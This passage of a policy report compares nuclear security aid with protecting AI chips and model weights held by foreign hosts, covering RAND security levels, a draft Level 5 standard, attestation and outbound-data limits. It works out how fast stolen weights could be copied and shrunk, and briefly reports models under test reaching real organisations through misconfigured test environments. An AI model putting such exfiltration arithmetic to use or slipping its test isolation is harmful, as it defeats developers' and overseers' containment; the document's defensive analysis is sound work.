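The most serious objection is that a hacker could steal the keys that sign the licences and issue permanent licences to smugglers. A hacker who disabled the licensing office could also stop data centres around the world, including the hospital and bank systems that run on them. Nvidia has made a similar argument against "kill switches" in its chips, saying they would create weaknesses that hostile governments and criminals could exploit. It also has a commercial interest in opposing them, since customers may avoid chips that a supplier can turn off.

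Foreign governments might object even if the keys were perfectly safe. A country that relied on the chips for public services would give Washington the power to shut them down in a trade dispute. G42 would also find its "sovereign AI" harder to sell. Supporters can reply that these countries already depend on the United States for new chips and repairs, but losing those would disrupt services much more slowly than shutting down a data centre.

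Renewable licences would protect better against neglect by the host than against a change in US policy. If the US government dropped the requirement, the licensing office could issue every chip a code with no expiry date, and the chips would then work anywhere.

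## AI models on other companies' computers

The US has repealed its export control on model weights, so the protection of an American model on a foreign company's computers depends mainly on the developer's agreement with that company and on technology that lets the developer keep some control.

A developer cannot recall weights once somebody has posted them online. RAND (2024) cited leaks of two advanced models, one from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024. Meta had sent its model to approved researchers, and somebody posted it online soon afterwards. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Both copies came from outside the developer's own systems. However, both companies had shared these models quite freely, so the leaks are a poor guide to how a host would treat a closely guarded model.

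### Who holds the weights, keys and records

Developers put models on other companies' computers in three main ways. They rent machines and run their own software on them, supply the model to a cloud company that sells access to it, or install it on a customer's premises for the customer to run. The table shows the usual division of control, though individual contracts can differ.

| | Rented machines | Model sold by a cloud company | Model on a customer's premises |
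|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developer loads them onto the host's machines | Cloud company runs a copy | Customer runs a copy |
| Keys that decrypt the weights | Developer can keep them | Usually the cloud company | Customer, unless the machine has to request them |
| Building and machines | Cloud company or its landlord | Cloud company or its landlord | Customer |
| Records of how people use the model | Developer | Mostly the cloud company | Customer |
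| Records of who enters the building | Cloud company or its landlord | Cloud company or its landlord | Customer |

A developer that rents machines controls the software but not the building that houses them. Jain, Go and Mahajan (*CloakLM*, 2026) name OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral among the companies that give up physical control this way. They consider a finished model more exposed than one in training, which changes constantly and usually sits in a few closely managed clusters. A finished model may stay unchanged in the memory of the host's chips for long periods while it answers millions of requests.

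The developer's records show which accounts used its software, but only the host has records of who was near the machine. To investigate a suspected theft, the developer would need the host to have kept its door records and be willing to share them.

A cloud company that sells access to the model usually runs the software too, installing updates, handling customers' requests and keeping most of the records. It may in turn rely on another host. In Abu Dhabi, for example, Khazna builds the data centres that Microsoft uses. In May 2024 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that the company's deal with G42 could later involve exporting model weights. Microsoft said it could impose financial penalties on G42, enforce them through arbitration in London and seize assets in many countries, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad*.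 The threat of a penalty may make a host more careful, but a penalty would not delete a stolen copy of the weights.

Installing a model on a customer's premises most resembles the handovers of nuclear equipment. The customer runs the machines, hires the guards and controls the records, so the developer may learn of a lapse only if the customer reports it. Each additional site adds to the risk, because every copy of the weights is equally valuable to a thief. If a hypothetical developer had 200 customers, each with an independent 1% chance per year of having the weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

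The host also has less to lose than the developer if a thief copies a model, since the host may lose a customer while the developer loses its main product. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, consulted 21 experts about the security of AI data centres. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* warns that these sites are not on track to withstand the most capable state attackers. It treats weaknesses as especially urgent where several suppliers share responsibility for the defence. It also argues that private companies tend to spend too little on security because they do not bear the full cost of a breach.

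### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels according to which attackers a system could probably stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and Level 2 should stop most professional hackers looking for an easy target. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 should stop most ordinary operations by leading state hacking groups, and Level 5 should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

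Many of RAND's measures need work for as long as the weights are on site, unlike a wall or a locked door, which a builder can finish before handover. The table shows four kinds of this work. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break in.

| Work | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software updates | Within two weeks, or a month in difficult cases | Within 7 days on personal devices and 21 on production systems | Critical updates within 2 days on personal devices and 7 on production systems | No shorter deadline |
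| Staff vetting | None listed | None listed | Background checks for everyone; extensive screening every six months for people with access | Adds occasional tests of employees' integrity |
| Log review | Record who opened the weights | Record every sensitive action in a log that nobody can edit | Read samples by hand and search automatically for anomalies | Investigate any activity outside known patterns |
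| Testing | Internal review at least once a year | Penetration test by an outside firm | Continuous penetration tests, plus an expert outside team | Adds repeated attempts to steal the weights |

A data centre could meet Level 3 on the day of handover and fall short eight days after the next critical update is released, because nobody installed it. RAND proposes denying access to any device that misses the update deadline. But a host that needed to keep a service running would have a reason to grant exceptions.

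Staff vetting is also ongoing. At Level 3, RAND suggests letting at most 100 people run their own programs on the weights through a restricted channel. Screening 100 people twice a year means about four screenings a week. RAND also says guards should search the premises for intruders frequently, for example once an hour, which is almost 9,000 times a year.

Under RAND's Level 3 benchmark for AI developers, the security team has at least two dozen people or 5% of the organisation's staff, whichever is larger. A big cloud company could easily manage this, but a hospital or law firm running a model on its own premises probably could not. RAND did not apply the staffing figure to developers' customers, but it did recommend that any supplier able to access the weights have security comparable to the developer's.

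Ordinary cloud services fall short of the higher levels in other ways. Level 3 requires machines not shared with any other organisation, but cloud companies commonly put several customers on one machine. Level 4 requires at least a separate room for the developer's hardware. RAND suspected that a standard cloud service could not meet Level 4, though a specially designed one might.

It is also unclear whether the higher levels allow a host to run the model. RAND includes models on customers' premises among the environments it wants to protect. But its Level 3 measures bar any "third-party service" from accessing the weights, and Level 4 forbids all third-party access. Read strictly, these rules would prevent a developer from letting a cloud company or customer run its most sensitive models. Confidential computing might solve the problem by letting a host run a model without being able to read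 it.

The experts largely agreed on Levels 1 and 2 but disagreed sharply about the top two levels. Some thought the Level 3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND therefore presents the lists as rough guides rather than as a standard for certifying a host.

### The draft standard for Level 5

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have begun to turn RAND's highest security level, Level 5, into specific requirements. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that includes security engineers from AI companies, data centre operators and government specialists. The group wants AI companies to be able to reach Level 5 by 2028 or 2029. It also plans to produce a roadmap and working prototypes, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's web page *The Security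 Level 5 Taskforce*.

The document is a preliminary draft from March 2026. It focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as constructing buildings and designing chips, so it sets no timetable for software updates.

Under the draft, a company would keep its most sensitive weights in "weight enclaves", isolated groups of machines that run only approved software. Each enclave would occupy a single site, and neither it nor the wider network around it would connect to the internet. Staff would have to carry large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted drives. This setup could suit a company that uses a model for its own research, but not one that wants to sell access to a public chatbot from the same machines. RAND had also found that running commercial services at Level 5 would need further research.

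Much of the protection would depend on daily routines. At least two authorised people would have to be in the secure areas at all times, escort everyone else and record what visitors did. The company would continuously verify that its AI chips were running approved code. It would also test whether anyone could smuggle data out, but the draft lets each company decide how often.

The company would rescreen staff every 13 to 18 months, depending on how sensitive their jobs were, or sooner if they behaved suspiciously. This is less frequent than the six-month interval in RAND's Level 3. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet people thoroughly enough without government help. They also have not settled how to vet foreign citizens or staff at offices abroad, a gap that would matter to most foreign hosts.

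Another unresolved issue is who should certify the buildings. The draft gives this job to the company's own chief security officer or site security manager, but raises the question of whether such a certificate would provide real assurance. The American teams that rated their own upgrades at Russian nuclear sites had a similar conflict of interest.

Failing closed would make the draft's network links less reliable. Data travelling between sites would pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one would not expose it, but the link would stop if either device broke. If each device worked 99% of the time and they failed independently, the link would be down for about seven days a year, compared with fewer than four for a single device. Backup arrangements still need to be worked out.

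### Limiting how fast data can leave

The weights of an advanced model fill very large files. IAPS notes that nobody could memorise them, and that their size makes them harder to send out unnoticed. A host can take advantage of this by limiting the speed of its outbound connections. The time a thief needs is

time to copy = size of the file in bits ÷ speed of the link in bits per second.

One terabyte of weights is 8 trillion bits. Over a link of 1 gigabit (1 billion bits) per second, copying them takes about 2.2 hours. If the host limits the link to 10 megabits (10 million bits) per second, it takes about 9.3 days.

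The extra time is useful only if staff check the traffic records often enough to catch a theft in progress. With weekly checks, a thief who starts just after one can take about three-quarters of the file before the next. With monthly checks, the thief can take all of it. An engineer might also raise the limit to move a large file and forget to lower it, which would cut the time back to 2.2 hours. Customers would be unlikely to complain, because the service would work at least as well as before.

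A thief may not need the whole file either. RAND notes that models still work reasonably well when each weight is stored in only 4 bits. If the original weights used 16 bits each, the thief could shrink the terabyte to 250 gigabytes and copy it in 2.3 days over the slower link. In some models, a quarter of the weights might be enough for dangerous capabilities. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth the size of the full file.

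For Level 4, RAND suggests a hardware-enforced limit on outbound data of about 5% of the size of the weights per year. For one terabyte of weights, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or an average of about 12,700 bits per second. The table compares this limit with the other two. Its last column assumes the model sends each user 25 words per second as uncompressed text, at six bytes per word.

| Outbound limit | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Time to copy 100 gigabytes | Users the model could serve at once |
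|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes | About 830,000 |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 22 hours | About 8,300 |
| 12,700 bits per second | 20 years | 2 years | About 10 |

The strictest limit would protect the weights for years but would make it impossible to run a popular chatbot from that site. This helps explain why the experts RAND interviewed disagreed about outbound limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive. Both views are reasonable for different uses of a model, since a research laboratory may need to send out only short results, whereas a chatbot has to send text to all its users.

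Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the traffic, such as combining results before they leave the enclave. They also favour a physical limit, which would hold even if nobody noticed the theft. An engineer could not relax it by changing settings, but somebody would still have to check that nobody had replaced the equipment or added another cable. The draft does not yet specify the limit.

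Limits on individual accounts need similar care. As one option for Level 3, RAND suggests letting approved researchers take 1 gigabyte of results a month out of the protected system, with a cap of perhaps 50 accounts. One dishonest researcher would need about 83 years to remove a terabyte, but an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts would need 20 months, or two months for 100 gigabytes. Staff therefore have to close accounts that people no longer need and watch for accounts that behave alike.

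A limit on outbound speed can become too loose even if nobody changes it, which is an example of ageing as defined earlier. If researchers find a better way to compress models, a thief will be able to take a useful copy sooner at the same speed. The host would need the developer to tell it when to lower the limit.

Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had introduced preliminary limits on outbound data from the systems that held its model weights. A developer that relies on such limits needs them at every host that has a copy of the weights, because a thief can target the host with the fastest connection.

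Outbound limits also do little to protect the know-how behind a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a brief conversation is enough to convey some of the methods that improve AI systems. RAND has therefore proposed a separate set of five security levels for such knowledge.

### Confidential computing and the release of keys

Encryption easily protects weights in storage or on their way to a data centre, but they are harder to protect when a chip reads them to run the model. Reuters wrote in May 2024 that nobody could yet encrypt weights while they were in use, and Smith estimated that promising methods were at least a year away. Microsoft was considering alternatives, including a "vault within a vault", a separate part of the data centre with restricted access.

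RAND also judged in mid-2024 that confidential computing for AI chips was not ready for commercial use, though the experts it interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that the technology was important. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and other fields to rank possible improvements. Confidential computing came fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights came eighth.

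By 2026 Nvidia offered confidential computing on two generations of AI chips, Hopper and Blackwell. It can let a developer put encrypted weights on a host's machine and release the key only after checking what the machine is running. A typical system works as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip.
2. When the machine starts, it calculates a digital fingerprint of its software and signs the fingerprint with the chip's key.
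3. The developer's server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software.
4. If they match, the server sends the key that decrypts the weights, in a form that only the protected part of the machine can open.
5. The machine decrypts the weights inside the protected area and runs the model.

This check, called attestation, gives the developer some control after handing over the model. If the host installs unapproved software and restarts the machine, the server can withhold the key. The model stays locked unless the check succeeds, much as the AI chips would stop working unless their permission was renewed.

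However, both companies have to maintain this safeguard. Suppose somebody finds a security flaw in version 5 of the machine's software and the supplier releases version 6. If the host installs version 6 before the developer has approved it, the model will not start. If the developer approves version 6 but leaves version 5 on the approved list, a host that never updates can keep running the flawed software. A machine that already has the key might also keep working until its next restart. The draft Level 5 standard addresses this by requiring continuous checks.

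Confidential computing has limits even when everyone maintains it. Jain and colleagues explain that, on Nvidia's chips, it encrypts data travelling between the main processor and the AI chip. The weights are not encrypted in the AI chip's own memory, because decrypting them for every calculation would be too slow. Instead, the chip controls which programs can read them. Someone with physical possession of the machine may still be able to recover the weights, and chip makers exclude this risk from their security promises. A developer using confidential computing therefore still depends on the host's guards and locks.

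Every machine that handles the weights has to support the protection. A large model may run across many chips, and one unprotected machine can expose the part of the model it holds. Such exposure becomes more likely as a host replaces broken equipment or adds older chips to meet demand.

Confidential computing also slows a model down. Jain and colleagues put the delay at about 10% to 20% and write that most companies serve their models without this protection. They give no source for the second claim, and they are proposing a software defence of their own, but the delay gives companies a plausible reason to do without confidential computing. If it cut output by 10%, a data centre with $2 billion of AI chips would lose the equivalent of $200 million of those chips.

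The host cannot simply switch off the protection to regain speed if the developer's server sends keys only to protected machines. But the developer can relax this requirement, and may want to if customers complain about slow responses or a rival offers a faster service. The protection against the host therefore still depends on the developer's willingness to accept slower service.

### Test environments with a route to the internet

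AI companies test whether their models could help with hacking. The test environment should contain imitation targets and have no route to real ones. In 2026, Anthropic (July), Meta (August) and Google (September) disclosed that misconfigured test environments had allowed models under test to reach real organisations.

If the environments were open from the start, the fault was in the set-up, and a bigger maintenance budget would not have prevented it. These cases would count as lapses only if the environments were properly isolated at first and a later change reconnected them. The remedy would then be better control of changes, one of the seven elements NNSA used in Russia.

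When one company supplies the model and another runs the test, it can become unclear who is responsible for isolating the test environment. The developer may assume that the testing company has closed the network, while the testing company assumes that the developer's software blocks outside connections. A contract can assign the task to one of them, but somebody still has to check that the environment is isolated.

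An outbound limit would be a poor substitute for isolation. It protects weights because they are so large, but a program can contact an outside computer with very little data, which even the strictest limit in the table would allow.

Staff can test the isolation by trying to reach an outside address from inside the environment before the model starts. If the attempt succeeds, they should not start the model. They need to repeat the check after every change to the network. RAND also recommends frequently comparing a system's software with an approved copy. This would reveal later changes, but if the approved copy contained the original mistake, the system would pass every time.

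## What decides whether a measure lasts

The table compares the cases so far, which range from fences around Russian plutonium to software on AI chips in Abu Dhabi. It also adds a nuclear security centre near Beijing, which China and the United States opened together about ten years ago. Official contact between the two countries on nuclear security has since broken down. But a Chinese state body still runs the centre and hosted an unofficial meeting of Chinese and American experts there in July 2026, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group (NTI (2026)).

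| Case | Who pays after handover | Host's own reason to keep it | Can the provider still look? | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian nuclear sites after 2014 | Russia | Stronger against outsiders than insiders | Hardly at all | Unknown | Expert opinion |
| One Russian site and one in Belarus, closed to Americans for years | Host | Unclear | Not until access resumed | Disrepair at one, several faults at the other | Direct, but only two sites |
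| Rotterdam port | Netherlands | Strong | Yes | Host expanded the screening | Good |
| Panama's ports | Panama | Weak | Yes | Little scanning before or after handover | Good on scanning rates |
| Portal monitors at US borders | United States (no handover) | Strong | Yes | Nearly all still operational in 2016 | Good on operation, weaker on detection |
| Hospitals with radioactive sources | Hospital, after three years | Weak | Only by visiting | Faults within the first few years | None after the warranty |
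| Research reactors | Operator, sometimes after a longer contract | Mixed | Only by visiting | Weak routines, some fixed later | Five reactors |
| Ukraine | Mostly still the United States | Strong, but war comes first | In part | Late handovers, losses in the fighting | Few public details |
| Centre near Beijing | Probably China | Strong | Through unofficial visits | Still in use | One notice from a co-host |
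| G42's data centres | G42 | Strong while it needs more chips | Through a voluntary pilot | Conditions on licences probably ended | Mostly G42's account |
| US standards for foreign data centres, 2025 | Host | Strong, since they gave access to chips | Planned | Washington dropped them before they applied | Public record |
| Model weights on hosts' machines | Host and developer | Weaker than the developer's | In part, through software | Too early to say | Very little |

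Only a few of these cases include outside observations of how a host managed alone. The cases are also not a fair sample, because auditors look for problems and donors prefer to talk about successes. Comparing them can therefore rule out some simple explanations, but it cannot show how often each kind of lapse happens.

### Money, staff and plans

GAO usually traces the risk that a measure will lapse to a lack of money, staff or plans. In 2000 it recommended that the Department of Energy estimate the full cost of its work in Russia, including help with running and maintaining the equipment. Over the next 25 years GAO made similar criticisms of the programmes for ports, hospitals and Ukraine.

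This explanation fits best where a host wanted to keep a measure but could not afford to. Hospital administrators in three countries doubted they could pay for alarms, and the Caribbean port that left alarms ringing for days was short of customs staff. A lack of money may also explain the disrepair at the closed Russian site, which went through the financial troubles of the late 1990s.

A lack of money does not explain why Panama's terminal operators refused to scan more containers even though the monitors worked, or why staff at some hospitals never changed the factory code on a door, which would have cost almost nothing. G42 has plenty of money, and no amount of spending at a data centre could have preserved standards that the US government had decided to drop.

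GAO's diagnosis may partly reflect its job of making recommendations to American agencies, which can write a plan or a cost estimate but can't make a foreign customs officer take an alarm seriously. But GAO also looked beyond budgets. In 2010 it called high-level Russian political commitment to the cooperation "questionable", and four years later Russia ended the cooperation for political reasons.

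### The host's own interest

A second explanation is that hosts keep the measures that are useful to them. This is plausible, but if the only evidence that a host values a measure is that the measure lasted, no case could disprove it. A fair test needs evidence from before the handover of whether the host valued the measure.

NNSA's programme plan claimed that a country develops a greater sense of ownership when it pays part of the installation cost at its ports. According to GAO, eight countries had contributed an estimated $44 million at 15 ports. For every dollar NNSA spent in each country, Belgium contributed about 29 cents, Spain about 14 cents and Panama less than half a cent.

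The results partly support NNSA's claim, because Antwerp scanned a far larger share of its containers than Panama did, and Spain later bought more equipment. But if Antwerp was the port with 200 alarms a day, its officers hardly ever did a second scan. Belgium had paid more than any other partner except Mexico, so paying for equipment evidently did not guarantee that staff would act on the alarms.

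This comparison is rough because GAO could not verify the contributions, and because Belgium is richer than Panama and handles fewer containers that only change ships. The list also leaves out the Netherlands, which had no formal cost-sharing arrangement but bought its own monitors for most of Rotterdam.

A host's interest can vary between tasks at the same site. The first scan at a port takes seconds, while a second scan holds up a lorry. In Russia, managers were happier to pay for fences than for controls that slowed production. The measures most at risk of lapsing are therefore those that take up the host's time every day and mainly protect other people.

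A host's interest in a measure is not always enough to make it last. Ukraine has strong reasons to want working detectors but cannot protect them from shelling. Foreign data centres had a strong interest in meeting the American standards of 2025, because doing so would have let them buy far more chips, but the provider lost interest before they did.

### Complexity and know-how

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, offers a third explanation in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). He argues that whether a nuclear power will share safety and security technology with another country, even a rival, depends in large part on how complex the technology is. A government can pass on a simple device by describing it, but a complex one also requires know-how that engineers acquire by working together and cannot fully write down. Sharing it takes close and lasting contact between the two sides' experts,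 which requires trust, and the provider risks giving away secrets about its own weapons.

Ding's historical cases include permissive action links, which are locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. In the early 1960s the United States let the Soviet Union know about the idea. The first locks were fairly simple, so the general concept was useful even without American engineers to install them.

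Later locks were more complex and more integral to the weapon's design. China asked for help with them in the 1990s, and the Clinton administration refused because it feared revealing too much about American warheads. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, dates scientific contact between the two countries to the political opening of the early 1970s and recalls that China was a latecomer to nuclear science, power and safety, and eager to learn. But contact between their weapons laboratories began only in the 1990s and broke down at the end of the decade amid American accusations of spying.

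After the attacks of September 2001, Pakistan received training and equipment for guarding its nuclear arsenal, but not the advanced locks. Some Pakistani officials also feared that an American lock might hide a way to disable their weapons, much as foreign buyers now worry about "kill switches" in AI chips. In Russia, by contrast, weapons scientists worked with American colleagues for years from the mid-1990s, and the United States could help with more demanding systems for controlling and accounting for nuclear material.

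Four cases cannot settle the argument, partly because scientists tend to trust each other more when their governments are on good terms. Washington might have refused China for political reasons even if the locks had been simple.

Ding's argument is also about sharing a technology rather than maintaining it, but it has an implication for maintenance. If engineers need years of contact to install a system, they may need further contact to repair it, so complex measures should suffer most when contact ends. The concrete blocks at Mayak should still delay a thief today, regardless of Russia's relations with the United States, but the computerised accounts at the same sites need people who understand the software.

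Russian insider controls were both more complex than fences and less welcome to managers, so they would be expected to lapse first whether complexity or the host's interest decides what lasts. Cases where the two factors favour different outcomes are more informative. A combination lock is very simple, but one Russian site left its storage gate open all day so that staff would not have to use the lock. Ukraine's electronic system for export licences is much more complex, but officials expanded it because it helped them do their work. In these two cases, the host's interest was a better predictor than complexity of whether the measure lasted.

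Whether a measure is too complex to last also depends on who has to run it. The Dutch could run dozens of portal monitors with little help, whereas NNSA had to teach customs officers in many other countries how to operate and repair them. By the end of 2011 it had trained about 2,560 foreign officials, an average of about 78 for each of the 33 countries in the programme. Some of those officials would have changed jobs within a few years.

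### Where AI resembles nuclear assistance

Software on an AI server needs maintenance even more often than a camera on a fence, as RAND's update deadlines show. The host also bears much of the burden of protecting something that other people value more, as a hospital does when it maintains an alarm to protect its cobalt. Confidential computing slows a model down, and strict customer checks can send business elsewhere, while the developer and the public would suffer most from a theft.

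A provider's access can depend on political events unrelated to security. While NNSA was negotiating with one country over a port, American forces in Iraq killed one of that country's citizens. Its government broke off the talks for nine months, and the two sides then had to start again. American officials could lose the ability to monitor an Emirati data centre just as suddenly, because the monitoring G42 has offered them is voluntary.

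Informal contact can survive when official contact does not, as it has at the centre near Beijing. People interviewed for GAO's 2020 audit thought that technical exchanges and training with Russia might still be possible and would help the United States learn more about the risks there. But people who attend a meeting at the Chinese centre can see that its conference rooms are in use and learn little about its laboratories.

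Governments may also hesitate to share AI safety technology with a rival, for reasons like Ding's. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that technical help with safety could also advance Chinese AI capabilities, and suggests that discussing incident reporting and risk management may be safer. It also draws on the example of the nuclear locks to argue that experts who already know each other can make later cooperation possible.

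### Where AI differs

AI hosts are generally much richer than the clinics and research institutes in the nuclear programmes. This removes the problem GAO worried about most, at least at large data centres.

The host also continues to need the provider. A port could use its portal monitor for years without buying another, but an AI company falls behind if it cannot get newer chips and models. The United States can therefore threaten to withhold something the host wants, which it could rarely do with a nuclear site. The threat works only if the provider is willing to carry it out. G42's 270-day approval also sets no security standard.

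Remote monitoring gives developers less of an advantage than it might seem, because NNSA had some too. Oak Ridge National Laboratory could tell from monthly data checks that a portal monitor was working, but GAO's staff had to visit the ports to learn that officers were ignoring alarms. Similarly, a developer can use attestation to check which software a machine is running, but not whether guards check badges.

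But where attestation applies, the developer can use it to withhold the key to the weights without the host's help, whereas Oak Ridge could only report a fault and hope somebody would fix it.

Attestation also reduces the need for the kind of exchange Ding describes. A developer can put a complicated safeguard on a host's machines without teaching the host how it works. The safeguard would then be harder for the host to tamper with but also harder to repair, and the host would depend on the developer and the chip maker for as long as it used the model.

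### Two ways in which AI is harder

Police sometimes recover stolen uranium, as they did in Georgia. A thief has to carry it across borders and find a buyer, so detectors at ports and crossings give the authorities a second chance to catch it. Nobody can be confident of having recovered copied model weights, because a seized drive may hold only one of many copies. There is also no equivalent of a border crossing where the authorities could detect the file once it has left the building.

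Short lapses matter more when a control protects model weights. A control that works 99% of the time is down for about 88 hours a year, which would be good for a port scanner. But a thief can copy a terabyte of weights over a 1-gigabit connection in 2.2 hours. So the control's average availability matters less than whether the model stays locked whenever the control is down.

Attackers also improve faster than physical barriers wear out. High winds and sea spray can damage radiation detectors at ports, as GAO noted in 2005, but corrosion is gradual and affects one port at a time. A newly discovered software flaw can, in a single day, expose every data centre that uses the program. Attackers may also have help from AI. In 2025 Google tightened its security after finding that a version of its Gemini model was close to a threshold at which it could help carry out damaging cyberattacks. AI models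 have become better at hacking since then.

A host could maintain a measure exactly as it was at handover and still lose much of the protection within a year or two. An agreement that only requires the host to keep the original equipment working would suit a fence better than a server.

### What an AI host's obligations would need

Hosts in the nuclear programmes often made promises that nobody could enforce. Regulators inside the United States have more power, but some of their rules still worked poorly. The RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compared American security rules for industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It concluded that such rules need capable institutions, clear requirements, ways to verify compliance, and enforcement. The first two columns of the table come from the study, and the last applies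 its findings to a company that hosts somebody else's chips or models.

| Element | How it fell short elsewhere | What an AI host's obligations would need |
|---|---|---|
| Capable institutions | The health department's investigators of medical privacy fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, to just 60 at one point, as complaints rose | A named inspector with enough technical staff to visit every important site |
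| Requirements | The government did not update its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants for more than a decade | Deadlines for software updates, and a date for revising the rules themselves |
| Verification | Defence contractors certified their own cybersecurity, until audits in 2019 found basic controls missing | Tests by outsiders who have a right to enter |
| Enforcement | Some electricity companies did not fully follow voluntary standards, and a 2005 law had to add penalties | A penalty that still works after the chips and weights have arrived |

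The first element should be easier for AI than for health care. The American law on medical privacy covers more than a million organisations, so 60 investigators had more than 16,000 each. Few companies develop the most advanced models, and a few large data centres hold them. One team could visit all of those centres if it had permission.

Outside checks of security measures are better than a company's own word, but they can also fail. Some of the scanning tools that payment companies used to check shops' security missed known flaws, so shops with serious weaknesses still received certificates. An AI inspector would occasionally need to check that the tests catch known flaws.

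Nuclear power has the strongest enforcement in the study. A company needs a licence to run an American reactor, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can suspend or revoke it, so poor security can stop the company from operating. A data centre that loses its American export approval can keep using the chips it has, unless those chips need renewable licences.

The law behind the chemical industry's security standards expired in 2023, so the government could no longer enforce them and companies were free to stop complying. Expiry would have the opposite effect on G42, because a company whose permission expires has to ask for a new one. An AI host's security duties would therefore be safer as conditions of a temporary permission than in a temporary rule.

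Mitch and colleagues sketch a law that would combine these elements for AI developers. It would apply most strictly to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as the repealed control on weights. Developers would report serious incidents within 72 hours, and government teams would try to break into their systems. A developer with a critical failure might have 30 days to fix it. If it didn't, fines could start at $10 million and rise by $5 million a day, up to perhaps 2% of annual revenue. A company with $5 billion in revenue would reach that limit after 18 days.

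This would be harder to enforce against a host abroad. An American inspector has no automatic right to enter a building in Abu Dhabi, and an American fine is hard to collect from a company with few American assets. The developer would have to write the duties into its contract with the host, and the host government would have to let inspectors in. Thirty days is also a long time to leave weights exposed. Unlike a fine, holding the keys would let the developer lock the model until the host had fixed the problem.

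The RAND study covers only American rules and included few interviews with current employees of AI companies. Public data on security performance was too limited to show which approach protects best. The study is therefore good evidence of how rules fail, but weaker evidence that a set of rules with all four elements would stop a determined government.

### Data centres under another country's law

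The host's government can also undo a protection. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) points out that local law may let a government order a company to disclose data or change how it operates. A host that obeyed such an order could break its promise to the developer. Better maintenance would not prevent this, and an inspector might never hear about the order.

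Brookings is also concerned that if much of America's AI industry came to rely on data centres in a few foreign countries, their governments could use that as leverage in a dispute, because moving the centres would be slow and expensive. This weakens the argument that hosts will comply with security measures because they need American chips, since each new data centre gives the host more bargaining power.

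Brookings treats physical attack separately because no agreement with the host can guarantee a building's safety. Its main example is Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf. Reinforced buildings and air defences can help, but they are expensive and may not stop repeated attacks by cheap drones.

Brookings therefore asks which work and equipment should go to which country, and on what terms, rather than whether the United States should build advanced data centres abroad at all. Models answer users faster from a nearby data centre, but they can be trained almost anywhere. This means a developer could keep its most sensitive work at home and place less valuable models abroad, so that a lapse there would do less harm.

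So far these are questions, not findings. Brookings published the paper in August 2026 as the start of a nine-month project, with money from Google's philanthropic arm. Brookings has yet to assess how likely each threat is or how well any particular host protects its site.

### Whether a measure that lapses is worth its cost

A measure can be worth buying even if it does not last. The American programme in Russia aimed to reduce the risk of theft "as quickly as possible", as GAO wrote in 2001, with systems less strict than those in the United States. By that standard, security that worked through Russia's worst years and then decayed could still have been worth the money.

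A hypothetical example shows how much it matters that a measure lasts. Suppose a $1 million system halves the yearly chance of a theft from 1% to 0.5%. If it works for five years, it prevents 0.025 thefts on average, so it pays for itself if a theft would do more than $40 million of damage. If it works for 15 years, that threshold falls to about $13 million. A nuclear bomb would do far more damage than either amount, so the system would be worth buying even if it lasted only five years. For a cheap alarm on a weak radioactive source, the extra ten years might determine whether the alarm is worth buying.

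The argument is less convincing for AI. Russia's uranium would have been in Russia with or without American fences, but advanced chips and weights reach a foreign data centre because somebody decided to send them, often after the host had promised to protect them. If the protection lapses, the provider has created a risk that it could have avoided. Microsoft argues that China would otherwise have supplied the UAE. This is a partial answer, since the Emirates would still have had AI data centres, but those data centres would not have held American weights.

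Model weights need protection for less time than plutonium does. Plutonium stays dangerous for thousands of years, so Russia will need to guard it long after the last American camera has failed. A model loses much of its value to a thief once anyone can download an equally capable one. If that took three years, a host's security measures would need to last only three years. By then, however, the host would probably have a newer model that needed up-to-date security.
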